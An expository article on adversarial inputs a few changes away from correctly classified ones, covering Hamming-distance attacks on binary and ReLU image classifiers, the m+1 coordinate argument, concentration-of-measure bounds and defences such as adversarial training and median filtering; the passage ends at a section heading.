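# Adversarial inputs a few changes away: small Hamming distance, deep classifiers and randomised defences

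## What it means for an adversarial input to be a few changes away

An adversarial input is one that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies close to an input the same classifier gets right. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as handwritten digits into ten numerals or emails into spam and legitimate mail. "Close" often means that a person could not tell the two inputs apart, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes adversarial inputs this way. Closeness can also be measured by Hamming distance, which is the number of coordinates (pixels, bits, words or features) in which the two inputs differ, however large each difference is. The open question is whether deep neural networks must have adversarial inputs at a small Hamming distance, and whether any defence gets rid of them.

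A 28-by-28 image in which every pixel is black or white is a string of 784 bits. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) on handwritten digits in this format, made from the standard MNIST collection. The network reached 99.0% accuracy. They then picked 100 images that it classified correctly, ten for each digit, and ran a greedy search on each. The search tries every pixel, flips the one that most lowers the network's confidence in the correct digit, and repeats until the classification changes. For 80% of the images, this took seven flips or fewer, which is less than 1% of the pixels.

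### Scores, boundaries and distance

An input has n coordinates, an attacker changes r of them, and the network assigns the input to one of m classes. In the digit case n is 784, m is 10 and r is at most 7 for most images. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Layers of units lie between the input and the scores. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it. In a ReLU network, that function leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Weighted sums are linear and the ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. This means the input space splits into regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input.

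The distance to the boundary, for a classifier f and an input x, is the smallest number of coordinate changes that alters the answer:

$$d_f(x) = \min\{\text{Hamming distance}(x, x') : f(x') \neq f(x)\}$$

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) includes a one-unit classifier small enough to work out by hand. It takes three bits, A, B and C, and answers 1 if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52, and 0 otherwise. When only A is on, the sum is 1.15 and the answer is 1. Switching A off brings the sum to 0 and the answer to 0, so this input is at distance one. When A and B are on and C is off, the sum is 2.10, and no single flip takes it below 0.95, so the answer stays 1. Switching off both A and B changes the answer to 0, so this input is at distance two. Because the distance depends on the input as well as the classifier, experimenters usually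 report an average or a median over many inputs.

### A few large changes, or many small ones

Researchers also write the Hamming distance as L0 and the ordinary Euclidean distance as L2. An L0 attacker can change only a few pixels, but each by as much as the input format allows, while an L2 attacker can change every pixel as long as the total length of the change stays small.

A faint change to every pixel and a full flip of a few pixels can have similar Euclidean lengths but look very different. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fooled small MNIST networks with changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Over 784 pixels, that gives a Euclidean length of about 0.06 × √784, or 1.7. Seven full flips have a length of √7, or about 2.6. A reader would barely notice the faint change but would easily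 see the seven flipped pixels. Balkanski and colleagues make the flips less noticeable by restricting them to the edges of strokes, which takes somewhat more flips.

A large change to a few pixels can also change an image's true class. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021) shows a black-and-white 7 that looks like a 9, even to a person, after the attack adds a short stroke at the upper left. Whether a network that reads it as a 9 has made a mistake depends on the definition used, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three incompatible definitions in the literature. Under "prediction change", the attacker wins if the classifier's answer changes at all. Under "corrupted instance", the attacker wins if the answer differs from the true class of the original input. Under "error region",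 which the paper recommends, the attacker wins only if the answer is wrong for the altered input. If the network's answer goes from 7 to 9 in this example, the attacker wins under the first two definitions but not the third. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original and the changes are too small to alter the true class. Adversarial risk, the probability that an attacker with a stated budget can make the classifier err on a random input, therefore depends on which definition is used.

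### Real-valued inputs and binary inputs

Two settings hide behind the phrase "change r coordinates", and results proved in one of them need not hold in the other.

In the real-valued setting, a changed coordinate may take any value. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) let every coordinate range from minus infinity to plus infinity in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They warn that their analysis does not apply directly to images, whose grey levels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. In the binary setting, each coordinate is 0 or 1, so the only possible change is a flip.

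The number of images an attacker can reach by changing only seven given pixels depends on the values each pixel can take. If the pixels are bits, the attacker can reach 2^7 = 128 images, counting the original. If they are grey levels, the number is 256^7, roughly 7 × 10^16. If they are real numbers, it is infinite, and the attacker can keep adjusting the same seven values continuously without adding to the Hamming distance. In general, r given bits allow only 2^r inputs, so an attacker on bits has to compensate for this small number by choosing which bits to flip. There are about 3.5 × 10^16 ways to pick seven pixels out of 784, and for a binary image each gives exactly one image at distance seven.

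Most attacks on grey or coloured images work by many small steps. Balkanski and colleagues point out that such steps are lost on binary images, because they vanish when the values are rounded back to black or white. Rounding MNIST images this way barely reduces accuracy, because nearly all their pixels are already close to black or white, and it removes any change to a pixel smaller than about half the range from black to white, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains. Sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount, can still work.

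Many real inputs are discrete. Software that reads cheques, licence plates, passports and receipts typically converts the scan to black and white before classifying it. Malware detectors often work from counts of keywords in a file, or from a list of features that are present or absent. A text is a sequence of words, and a spammer can replace only so many of them before the message loses its meaning. In a graph, such as a social network, a link between two nodes is either present or absent. Event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames, emit streams of discrete events that an attacker can add or remove. Domains can also restrict which changes are possible. For example, inserting a new object into a PDF file is easy, but removing one without corrupting the file is hard, so the keyword counts can only go up.

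### What the attacker wants, and what a failed attack leaves open

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. A targeted attack never needs fewer changes than an untargeted one and often needs more. Cheque fraud calls for a targeted attack because cheque readers classify the amount in figures and the amount in words separately and flag a mismatch. Balkanski and colleagues therefore had to change both readings to the same wrong sum, for example from 401 dollars to 701. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, but it matters for comparing theories because Shamir and colleagues analyse targeted attacks and Diochnos and colleagues analyse untargeted ones.

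An adversarial input can exist without being easy to find. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Their adversarial changes to images of digits brought accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, over ten times the size of those changes, made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

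The reverse mistake, treating a failed search as proof of safety, is more dangerous. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked malware detectors by following the gradient, the direction in which the detector's score falls fastest. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the alternatives because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. When the attackers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the search continued and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

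The number of changes in a successful attack is an upper bound on the input's distance to the boundary. A lower bound requires a proof, and a certified radius is a number of changes proved unable to alter the answer on a given input. Shi and colleagues found the exact distance for two small networks that tell 1s from 2s in images of 256 bits, by converting each network into a logical circuit from which they could read it off. The networks had similar accuracy (98.18% and 96.93%), but their test images lay on average 4.47 and 2.61 flips from the boundary, respectively, and in the less accurate network a single flip was enough to change the answer for some images. An exact distance of four certifies a radius of three. The method doesn't scale far. Deciding whether an input withstands a given number of flips is coNP-complete, which means roughly that a counterexample is quick to check once found,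 but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms, for every network, that none exists.

For large networks, researchers mostly fall back on robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a stated attack. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), for example, reports it for 20 steps of projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps, each pulled back if it exceeds the budget) with a budget of 8/255. This figure is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack could only lower it. It also doesn't measure robustness to other kinds of change, so a network that withstands a slight shift in every pixel may or may not withstand seven flips.

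### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs against the current network, trains on them with their correct labels, and generates new ones as the network changes. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form in 2013. They mixed a regularly updated pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training set and got the test error of a small network below 1.2%, against 1.6% with ordinary regularisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to generate the examples and also saw test error fall on MNIST. On harder tasks, adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Some of the benefit seems to carry over from one kind of change to another. In the event-camera experiments, training against an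 attack that spreads its changes widely more than tripled the median number of changes that a sparse attack needed. Shamir and colleagues nonetheless argue that adversarial training should not affect whether sparse adversarial inputs exist.

### From spam filters to single pixels

People were evading classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2017), trace the first systematic attacks to research on linear classifiers, with spam filters as the running example. They recall that some later hoped nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better.

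Two papers from 2013 showed that this hope was wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, working in image recognition, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and many of the resulting images also fooled networks trained separately on different data. Biggio and colleagues, working in computer security, altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it a 7. They also attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, representing each file by counts of about 100 keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The best attack on such a classifier keeps raising the count of the most heavily weighted keyword, so it often changed only one coordinate, a Hamming distance of one.

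Within a few years, researchers developed attacks designed to change few pixels. An early one, JSMA, picked out influential pixels and set them to an extreme value. Carlini and Wagner's attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) instead started with every pixel free to change, found an adversarial image, froze the pixel that contributed least, and repeated. According to Shamir and colleagues, Su and colleagues had reported by 2017 that altering one pixel was enough to change a deep network's classification of most test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

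### Four views

Three views compete to explain these findings, and a fourth concerns how to defend against them. Shamir and colleagues hold that the number of changes needed depends on the number of classes, m, and that an attacker free to choose the values of about m + 1 coordinates can steer a network to any class. Diochnos and colleagues attribute the findings to high-dimensional geometry. Almost every bit string lies near any set that is not very small (concentration of measure), so a classifier with even a 1% error rate has errors close to most inputs. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) argues that the distance depends on the particular network and its training, and that typical ReLU networks are less fragile than an arbitrary function on bits would be. Defenders use randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly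 altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer, in the hope that a few changed coordinates will seldom change that answer.

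## The view that a network with few outputs can be fooled through few inputs

A ten-class network turns the 784 pixels of a digit image into ten scores, and its answer depends only on those scores. To make the network treat one image like another, an attacker has to match ten numbers and can adjust 784. If the network were linear, the attacker could hold all but ten pixels fixed and solve ten equations in the ten remaining unknowns, and a solution would almost always exist. Shamir and colleagues extend this counting argument to deep ReLU networks and conclude that changing about m coordinates, where m is the number of classes, should be enough for a targeted attack, however many layers the network has.

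The argument doesn't depend on which inputs occur in practice, or on how much of the input space each class fills. It covers convolutional layers, max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) and any rule for turning scores into a label. However, it requires the unbounded real-valued inputs described earlier, and Shamir and colleagues aimed to describe typical networks and set aside contrived counterexamples.

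### Space cut by hyperplanes

The argument begins with a classifier that has no layers. Instead, h hyperplanes (flat surfaces of dimension n − 1, which are lines when n is 2) cut the input space into cells, and each cell has a label. Each hyperplane is the set of points where a linear expression equals zero, so a point's cell depends only on the signs of h linear expressions. Together these expressions are Mx + b, where M is a matrix with h rows and n columns, one column for each input coordinate. Twenty hyperplanes can create 2^20 cells, a little over a million, which is plenty for any realistic number of classes.

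Some pairs of cells are as far apart as possible. If one cell contains the points whose coordinates are all below 1, and another contains those whose coordinates are all above 2, an attacker has to change every coordinate to get from one to the other. But building those two cells takes 2n hyperplanes, and Shamir and colleagues are interested in cases where h is much smaller than n.

Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for reaching a target cell by changing few coordinates. Suppose the target cell has the sign pattern S, a list of h plus and minus signs. If some combination of at most r columns of M has exactly the signs in S, an attacker can reach the target cell from any point in any other cell by changing at most r coordinates.

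To prove it, write the combination of columns as Md, where d is a vector with at most r nonzero entries. Start at x and move to x + cd for some positive number c. Then

$$M(x + cd) + b = (Mx + b) + c \cdot Md$$

The first term on the right stays fixed as c grows, so the second term eventually outweighs it in every row. Each row then takes the sign of Md, which is the sign S requires, so x + cd is in the target cell. It differs from x only where d is nonzero. The condition isn't necessary, because a row that already has the right sign could move toward its hyperplane without crossing it.

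If the entries of M are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, we can estimate how many input coordinates are needed before such a combination is likely to exist. For r = 1, a single column must have the right pattern of signs. Each column has it with probability 1/2^h, so a match becomes likely once n exceeds 2^h. For h = 20, that is about a million coordinates, roughly the number of pixels in a one-megapixel photograph.

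Allowing two changes makes an enormous difference. The combinations of two columns form a plane. On one full turn around the origin of that plane, each of the h rows changes sign twice, so the turn passes through 2h different sign patterns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns, and together they supply about n²h patterns. This exceeds the 2^h patterns that exist once n is above

$$\sqrt{2^h / h}$$

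which is about 229 when h = 20.

Shamir and colleagues could not prove this second estimate, because pairs that share a column also share some of their patterns, so they checked it by computer. With h = 20 and n = 250, there are 31,125 pairs, and each passes through 40 patterns, for a total of about 1.2 million. Independent draws of that number would cover about 70% of the million or so possible patterns, but the pairs in a random matrix covered only about 35%. The condition therefore holds for about a third of target cells at n = 250, which is too few to say that two changes typically suffice. Coverage climbs quickly towards 100% as n grows. At n = 784, the size of an MNIST image, the pairs supply nearly twelve times as many patterns, counting repeats, as there are to cover.

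For larger r, again treating different choices of columns as independent, the requirement becomes that n exceeds

$$2^{h/r} / h^{(r-1)/r}$$

up to constant factors. With h = 20 and r = 3, each triple of columns passes through 382 patterns, and 27 coordinates already provide enough triples to match the total.

### Following a path through a deep network

A deep network has no single matrix M. If it contains t ReLU units, each of which can be on or off, it can have up to 2^t linear pieces, and a long move in one direction may pass through many of them. Shamir and colleagues therefore move in short steps and recompute the local matrix whenever the piece changes. The attacker starts from an input x and picks any input y that the network puts in the target class. The two may differ in every coordinate. The procedure then runs as follows:

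1. Draw a straight line from x to y in the input space and compute the m scores at every point on it. The scores trace a path made of straight segments, from the scores of x to the scores of y.
2. Choose any m coordinates of x and freeze the others. With only these free, the network is a piecewise linear map from m numbers to m numbers.
3. Near x, this map is linear, with an m × m matrix A. To move the scores in a direction v along the path, move the free coordinates in the direction A⁻¹v.
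4. Keep going until a ReLU unit switches on or off, or the path bends. Compute the new direction and repeat until the scores equal those of y.

The resulting input z differs from x in at most m coordinates but has exactly the same scores as y, and so the same label. The attacker uses y only to find a path through the space of scores. This path is needed because a network may be unable to produce some combinations of scores, and a path computed from real inputs avoids them.

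The argument depends on the Hamming distance staying at most m however many times the same m coordinates are adjusted. The network receives only the final input, so the intermediate changes do not affect its output. The argument fails for Euclidean distance, because thousands of tiny adjustments can add up to a large one.

Two things can stop the procedure. The first is a local matrix A with no inverse, which Shamir and colleagues consider unlikely enough to ignore. The second is what they call a reflection, and the function |u| gives a one-dimensional example. An attacker who starts at u = 1 and tries to lower the score must move left while u is positive. Once u passes zero, the slope reverses and the attacker must move right. The procedure is therefore stuck at zero, even though the slope is never zero on either side.

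The same thing happens in higher dimensions. When a ReLU unit switches, A changes by a matrix of rank one, so the required direction turns back exactly when the determinant of A (the factor by which A scales volumes, with a sign for orientation) changes sign. This connects reflections to a standard theorem, which says that a piecewise linear map from n numbers to n numbers can reach every output if the determinants of all its pieces have the same nonzero sign. *A note on surjectivity of piecewise affine mappings* (Radons, 2017) proves that it is enough to check the pieces that extend to infinity. Invertible pieces alone do not guarantee that the map reaches every output, because their determinants may differ in sign. For example, |u| has slopes of −1 and +1 and never reaches a negative number.

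Shamir and colleagues avoid reflections by freeing one more coordinate. With m + 1 free coordinates, the m equations on the far side of a ReLU boundary have a line of solutions. In general that line crosses the boundary, so half of it lies on the far side. The attacker heads for a random point on that half and never has to turn back at the crossing. The extra coordinate is why the predicted number of changes is m + 1.

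### Eleven pixels on MNIST

Shamir and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with a small network that had one hidden layer of 256 units and 95.72% accuracy on test images. They allowed only the 11 pixels whose values vary most across the training images to change, and ran the randomised procedure 1,000 times, abandoning any run that took more than 2,000 steps or strayed further from the path than the best run so far. Many runs failed, but others followed the path to its end. By changing the same 11 pixels by different amounts, the successful runs turned one image of a 7 into inputs that the network classified as each of the other nine digits. When the target was a 3, all ten scores matched the target's to two decimal places. The procedure never succeeded when only 10 pixels could change.

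The contrast between 10 and 11 pixels is what one would expect if reflections are common and a spare coordinate avoids them. But the demonstration uses one image and one shallow network, and failing with 10 pixels doesn't mean that no adversarial input exists at that distance. The attacker also tries to reproduce all ten scores exactly, which isn't necessary to change the label. So m + 1 seems better read as a number of changes that should suffice than as the number an attacker needs. On the black-and-white digits described earlier, most images changed class after seven flips or fewer, although those attacks were untargeted.

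### When the path never arrives

Even if nothing stops the procedure, it might take infinitely many steps without reaching the target. Shamir and colleagues call this a soft failure and rule out one form of it. With m free coordinates and finitely many invertible matrices, the distance moved in the input is at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved in the scores, so the free coordinates cannot move infinitely far while the scores cover a path of finite length. But the steps can still shrink and converge to a point that isn't the target, which they call a sinkhole. They suggest detecting sinkholes by requiring minimum progress at each step, and escaping them through the random choices that the spare coordinate allows. They leave open whether this always works.

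It doesn't always work, as a very small network shows. Let the network have three inputs and one score,

$$f(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| - x_3$$

and let the sign of the score decide between two classes. This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because |u| is the sum of ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), and u is their difference. Every linear piece has slopes of +1 or −1 in x₁ and x₂, so no piece is singular. There is one output, so m = 1, and the prediction is that two free coordinates should be enough.

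The starting input is (1, 2, −1), where the score is 4, and the target input is (0, 0, 1), where the score is −1. Only x₁ and x₂ can change, while x₃ stays at −1. The next table shows one possible run of the randomised procedure.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.118 | 1.118 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0 | 1.038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 |

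At each boundary, the spare coordinate lets the run continue into the next piece. But the run spirals in towards x₁ = x₂ = 0, and its score never gets below 1. No amount of randomness can help, because |x₁| + |x₂| cannot be negative, so the score is at least 1 while x₃ stays at −1. Changing x₃ alone, from −1 to 4, brings the score to −1. The input therefore has an adversarial neighbour at a Hamming distance of one, but an attacker who frees only x₁ and x₂ can't reach it.

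So the procedure cannot start from an arbitrary set of m + 1 coordinates, although Shamir and colleagues describe it that way, and a careful choice does not work for every network either. Suppose a network's score is the largest of its n inputs, and every coordinate of the starting input is 1. The score becomes negative only when all n coordinates are negative, so the attacker has to change every one. Each linear piece of this network depends on a single coordinate, which makes most of the local slopes zero, but removing the zeros does not remove the difficulty. If small random multiples of the other coordinates are added to each of the n terms, a few coordinates would still have to push nearly all n terms down at once. That is the sign-pattern problem from the hyperplane theorem with about n hyperplanes instead of twenty, and a few columns are then very unlikely to contain the right combination.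 Shamir and colleagues set aside contrived networks of this kind, but the example shows that m + 1 can't be a law for all piecewise linear networks, and that the number of outputs alone can't determine how many coordinates an attacker must change.

Unreachable scores do not require perfectly tuned weights. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) study whether a network can produce every output from some input, and they show that two-layer ReLU networks cannot for a set of weights with positive volume. Their example works like the small network above. ReLU units never output negative numbers, so if all the weights leading into a score are positive, the score cannot fall below a fixed value. A set with positive volume can still be very small, however. If the signs were random, a score fed by 256 hidden units would have all-positive weights with probability 1/2^256.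 Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that some modern building blocks can reach every output for any choice of weights. An example is a layer that normalises its input, transforms it, and adds the result to the original input. Their proofs let every coordinate change, though, so they do not guarantee that an attacker who can change only a few coordinates will reach a given output.

Checking a particular network for gaps is hard in general. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network with one output can reach every value, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The problem takes polynomial time when the number of free inputs is fixed, so an attacker on a shallow two-class network, who frees two coordinates at a time, could test every pair. With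 more classes, the attacker frees more coordinates and has to match several scores at once. Radons, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *An Open Newton Method for Piecewise Smooth Systems*, note that deciding whether a general piecewise linear system has any solution is NP-complete.

### Are the pieces of a trained network invertible?

The procedure also relies on the local matrices having full rank, so that the free coordinates can move the scores in every direction. Shamir and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a random matrix of real numbers is singular with probability zero, and that a network has only finitely many pieces. But the local matrix of a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices in which every unit that is off contributes a row of zeros, not a matrix of independent random numbers. If fewer than m units in some layer are on, the product cannot have rank m, whatever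 the weights are.

This happens with positive probability even in random networks. *Local and Global Topological Complexity Measures of ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden, 2022) studies flat regions, where a network's single output is constant. Its formula for random networks with n inputs and one hidden layer implies that a flat region exists with probability 1 if there are at most n hidden units, and with probability at least one half if there are at most 2n + 1. In deeper networks, the probability is at least as high. Shamir and colleagues also assume that boundaries are in general position, which is a safer assumption. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) shows that the boundaries of a ReLU network cross transversally for almost every choice of weights, but a network that satisfies this condition can still have flat regions.

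None of this matters much for the MNIST experiment if the weights behave like random ones. Only 11 inputs change, while the network has 256 hidden units, so Grigsby and colleagues' formula gives an extremely low probability of a region where every unit is off.

Results about random networks may not hold after training, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) warn in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, where they trace a line of such results back to the 2019 argument. Evidence suggests that training reduces rank. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the effective rank of a network's features, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it drops sharply after a short initial phase of training, by a factor of up to 300 in the largest fully connected network.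 *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) gives a theoretical reason: in very deep networks, the size of the weights needed to represent a function grows with the rank of its local linear maps, so training that keeps weights small favours functions of low rank.

A matrix with low effective rank can still be invertible. For example, it might stretch one direction a great deal and nine others by tiny amounts. To move the scores in one of the weak directions, the attacker then has to make very large changes to the pixels. The 2019 argument allows changes of any size, so its conclusion still holds in that setting. It may not hold for inputs with a limited range, and Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the argument doesn't bound how far a coordinate moves.

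Some of a trained network's weights stay random, however. In the two-layer networks that Melamed and colleagues analyse, gradient descent leaves the first-layer weights at their starting values in every direction in which the training data don't extend. A pixel that is zero in every training image is such a direction, so an attacker who changes pixels of this kind acts through first-layer weights that are still random. The 11 pixels in the MNIST experiment were instead chosen because they vary the most. The procedure succeeded there too, so the trained weights of that one network were evidently invertible enough.

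### What the argument predicts about defences

Shamir and colleagues conjecture that sparse targeted attacks should exist whenever the map from inputs to scores is piecewise linear. If they are right, a defence that keeps the same number of classes and the piecewise linearity should fail. Such defences include adding layers to the network, putting an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) in front of the classifier to clean up its inputs, and adversarial training, which changes only the weights. Shamir and colleagues accept that adversarial training seems to help against the kind of attack used in training, but they expect the retrained network to have new adversarial inputs at a small Hamming distance.

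This prediction is weaker than it may sound. If an ordinary network is fooled after one or two changes and an adversarially trained one only after nine or ten, m + 1 changes are enough to fool both on a ten-class task, even though the training has made the second network much more robust. Refuting the prediction would require exact calculations or certificates, not just failed attacks, showing that inputs withstand more than m + 1 changes of any size. This kind of robustness is possible in principle. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) gives conditions under which classifiers exist that withstand a few pixel changes of unrestricted size.

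Adi Shamir later proposed a different explanation of adversarial inputs, in which adversarial training does have an effect. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) consider two classes and Euclidean distance, and start from the common belief that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. They argue that the decision boundary moves close to this surface early in training, and later bends into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A tiny step off the surface can then cross the boundary. On CIFAR-10, attacks confined to the surface had to travel about six times as far as unrestricted ones. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which pushes the boundary further from the images. The two accounts can both be right, because a boundary can move further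 away in Euclidean distance and still be crossed by changing a few inputs by any amount. But the 2019 argument does not explain why small Euclidean changes work, and the 2019 paper lists Euclidean distance among its open questions.

Shamir and colleagues name two kinds of defence that might escape their 2019 conjecture. One is an image filter such as the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. They reason that such filters are usually discontinuous and so break the path into isolated parts. This reason looks wrong for the median filter, because the median of a set of real numbers is a continuous, piecewise linear function of them, as is the maximum in max-pooling, which their argument covers.

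A median filter might help for a different reason, which is that it limits the influence of any one pixel. If an attacker sets one pixel in a window of nine to any value, the median stays between the two middle values of the other eight. To push it beyond the range of the untouched pixels, the attacker has to control five of the nine. Over much of the input space, changing a single pixel doesn't affect the median, so the local matrices can be singular and the procedure can get stuck. Shamir and colleagues note that earlier work constructed adversarial inputs against such filters, but not at a small Hamming distance.

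The other possible defence is to add random noise to the input before classifying it, so that the attacker doesn't know the exact starting point of the path or the scores there. Shamir and colleagues caution that the noise may reduce accuracy, and that it must be random enough that the attacker can't try all the possibilities. The noise must also be strong enough to change the classification. In the MNIST example, the altered 7 scored 18.69 for the digit 3 and 8.84 for the digit 9, the next highest, so noise would have to close a gap of nearly ten points before 9 scored higher than 3.

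## The view that high-dimensional bit strings leave no imperfect classifier safe

The second view holds that the geometry of bit strings lets an attacker succeed by flipping bits, even though a bit can only flip and so leaves less room for changes than a real number. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs that are equally likely to be any of the 2^n strings of n bits. They prove that if a classifier gets 1% of these strings wrong, then about half of all strings lie within 1.17√n flips of a misclassified string. The argument applies to every task and to every classifier that makes any errors, whether it is a deep network or a lookup table, and however many classes it has.

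### Why most strings are close to an error

A random string of 784 bits has 392 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √784/2 = 14, so more than 99% of strings have between 350 and 434 ones. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when a string has at most 359 ones, which is true of about 1% of strings. To make the classifier get a string with 392 ones wrong, an attacker has to switch off 33 of them. About half of all strings have 392 ones or fewer, so they are within 33 flips of an error.

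These errors form a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some distance of a centre (here, the string of 784 zeros). Harper proved in 1966 that no set of the same size has fewer strings within r flips of it than a ball does. This is an isoperimetric inequality, like the rule that a circle has the shortest boundary for its area. No other arrangement of the same number of errors is therefore better for a defender. If the errors were scattered at random instead, more than 99.9% of strings would be errors or be one flip away from one.

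For large n, the number of flips that takes the exposed share from μ (the error rate) to μ′ is at most about

$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the middle. With 784 bits and 1% error, this gives 33 flips for half of all strings and about 65 for 99% of them. Lowering the error rate doesn't help much. A classifier that errs on one string in a million still has an error within about 67 flips of half of all strings.

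Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the result to any product distribution, meaning that the coordinates are independent but each can have its own possible values and probabilities. The bits may then be biased, and the coordinates may be grey levels or words instead of bits. They use a bound due to Talagrand. For any set S of inputs, the share of inputs within r changes of S is at least

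$$1 - \frac{e^{-r^2/n}}{\text{share}(S)}$$

One derivation starts from D(x), the Hamming distance from an input x to the set S. Changing one coordinate of x changes D by at most 1. If the coordinates are independent, McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives a probability of at most exp(−2t²/n) that D is at least t below its average, a. The same bound holds for the probability that D is at least t above a.

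1. On S itself, D is zero, which is a below the average. So the share of S is at most exp(−2a²/n).
2. An input more than r changes from S has a D more than r − a above the average. If r is at least a, the share of such inputs is at most exp(−2(r − a)²/n).
3. Multiply the two shares. Because a² + (r − a)² is at least r²/2, the product is at most exp(−r²/n). Dividing by the share of S gives the bound. If r is less than a, the first step is enough by itself.

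The first step shows that inputs can't be far, on average, from a large set S. If S contains 1% of the inputs and n is 784, the average distance to S is at most 42.5 bit flips.

To apply the bound to a classifier, let S be the set of its errors. With 1% error and n = 784, the bound gives no information below 61 changes, but it guarantees that at least half of all inputs are within 65 changes of an error, and 99% are within 85. For uniform bits, the exact calculation reached half at 33 changes, about half the number that the more general bound requires. Both numbers grow like √n. Mahloujifar and colleagues list other spaces that concentrate in a similar way, including the sphere, the Gaussian distribution, and permutations under Hamming distance.

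### What the attacker has to achieve

These results use the "error region" definition of a successful attack, which requires f(x′) ≠ c(x′), where f is the classifier's answer, c is the true class and x′ is the input the attacker makes from x. Of the other two definitions introduced earlier, prediction change requires f(x′) ≠ f(x) and corrupted instance requires f(x′) ≠ c(x).

The three definitions can disagree completely. Suppose the true class of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, and the classifier is always right. Flipping any single bit changes both the true class and the classifier's answer. The attacker therefore succeeds on every input with one flip under the first two definitions, but the adversarial risk under the third is zero however many bits the attacker may flip.

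Diochnos and colleagues also found large differences for a classifier learned by a standard algorithm. Their inputs have 100 bits, and the true class is 1 when every bit in a certain subset is on. The algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be on. For each training example of class 1, it drops from the rule any bit that is off. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one random string in a million belongs to class 1. The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The resulting classifier answers 0 on nearly everything and is almost always right.

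To change this classifier's answer from 0 to 1, an attacker has to switch on every bit that is off, which takes about 50 flips. To make the classifier wrong, the attacker only has to switch on the bits that are off among the 20 that determine the true class, which takes about 10 flips. The true class is then 1, but the classifier still answers 0. The classifier is therefore about five times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition.

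When the √n theorem is applied to an image, the error it finds within 33 flips may be an error because the flips changed the true class, which is not what people usually mean by fooling a network. Concentration can also bound the number of flips needed to change a prediction, by expanding a class instead of the set of errors. If a classifier divides the 784-bit strings equally between two classes, at least 98% of strings lie within 33 flips of the other class. This is true even of a classifier that is always right, so it is not evidence of a fault.

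### Pixels that can take any value from black to white

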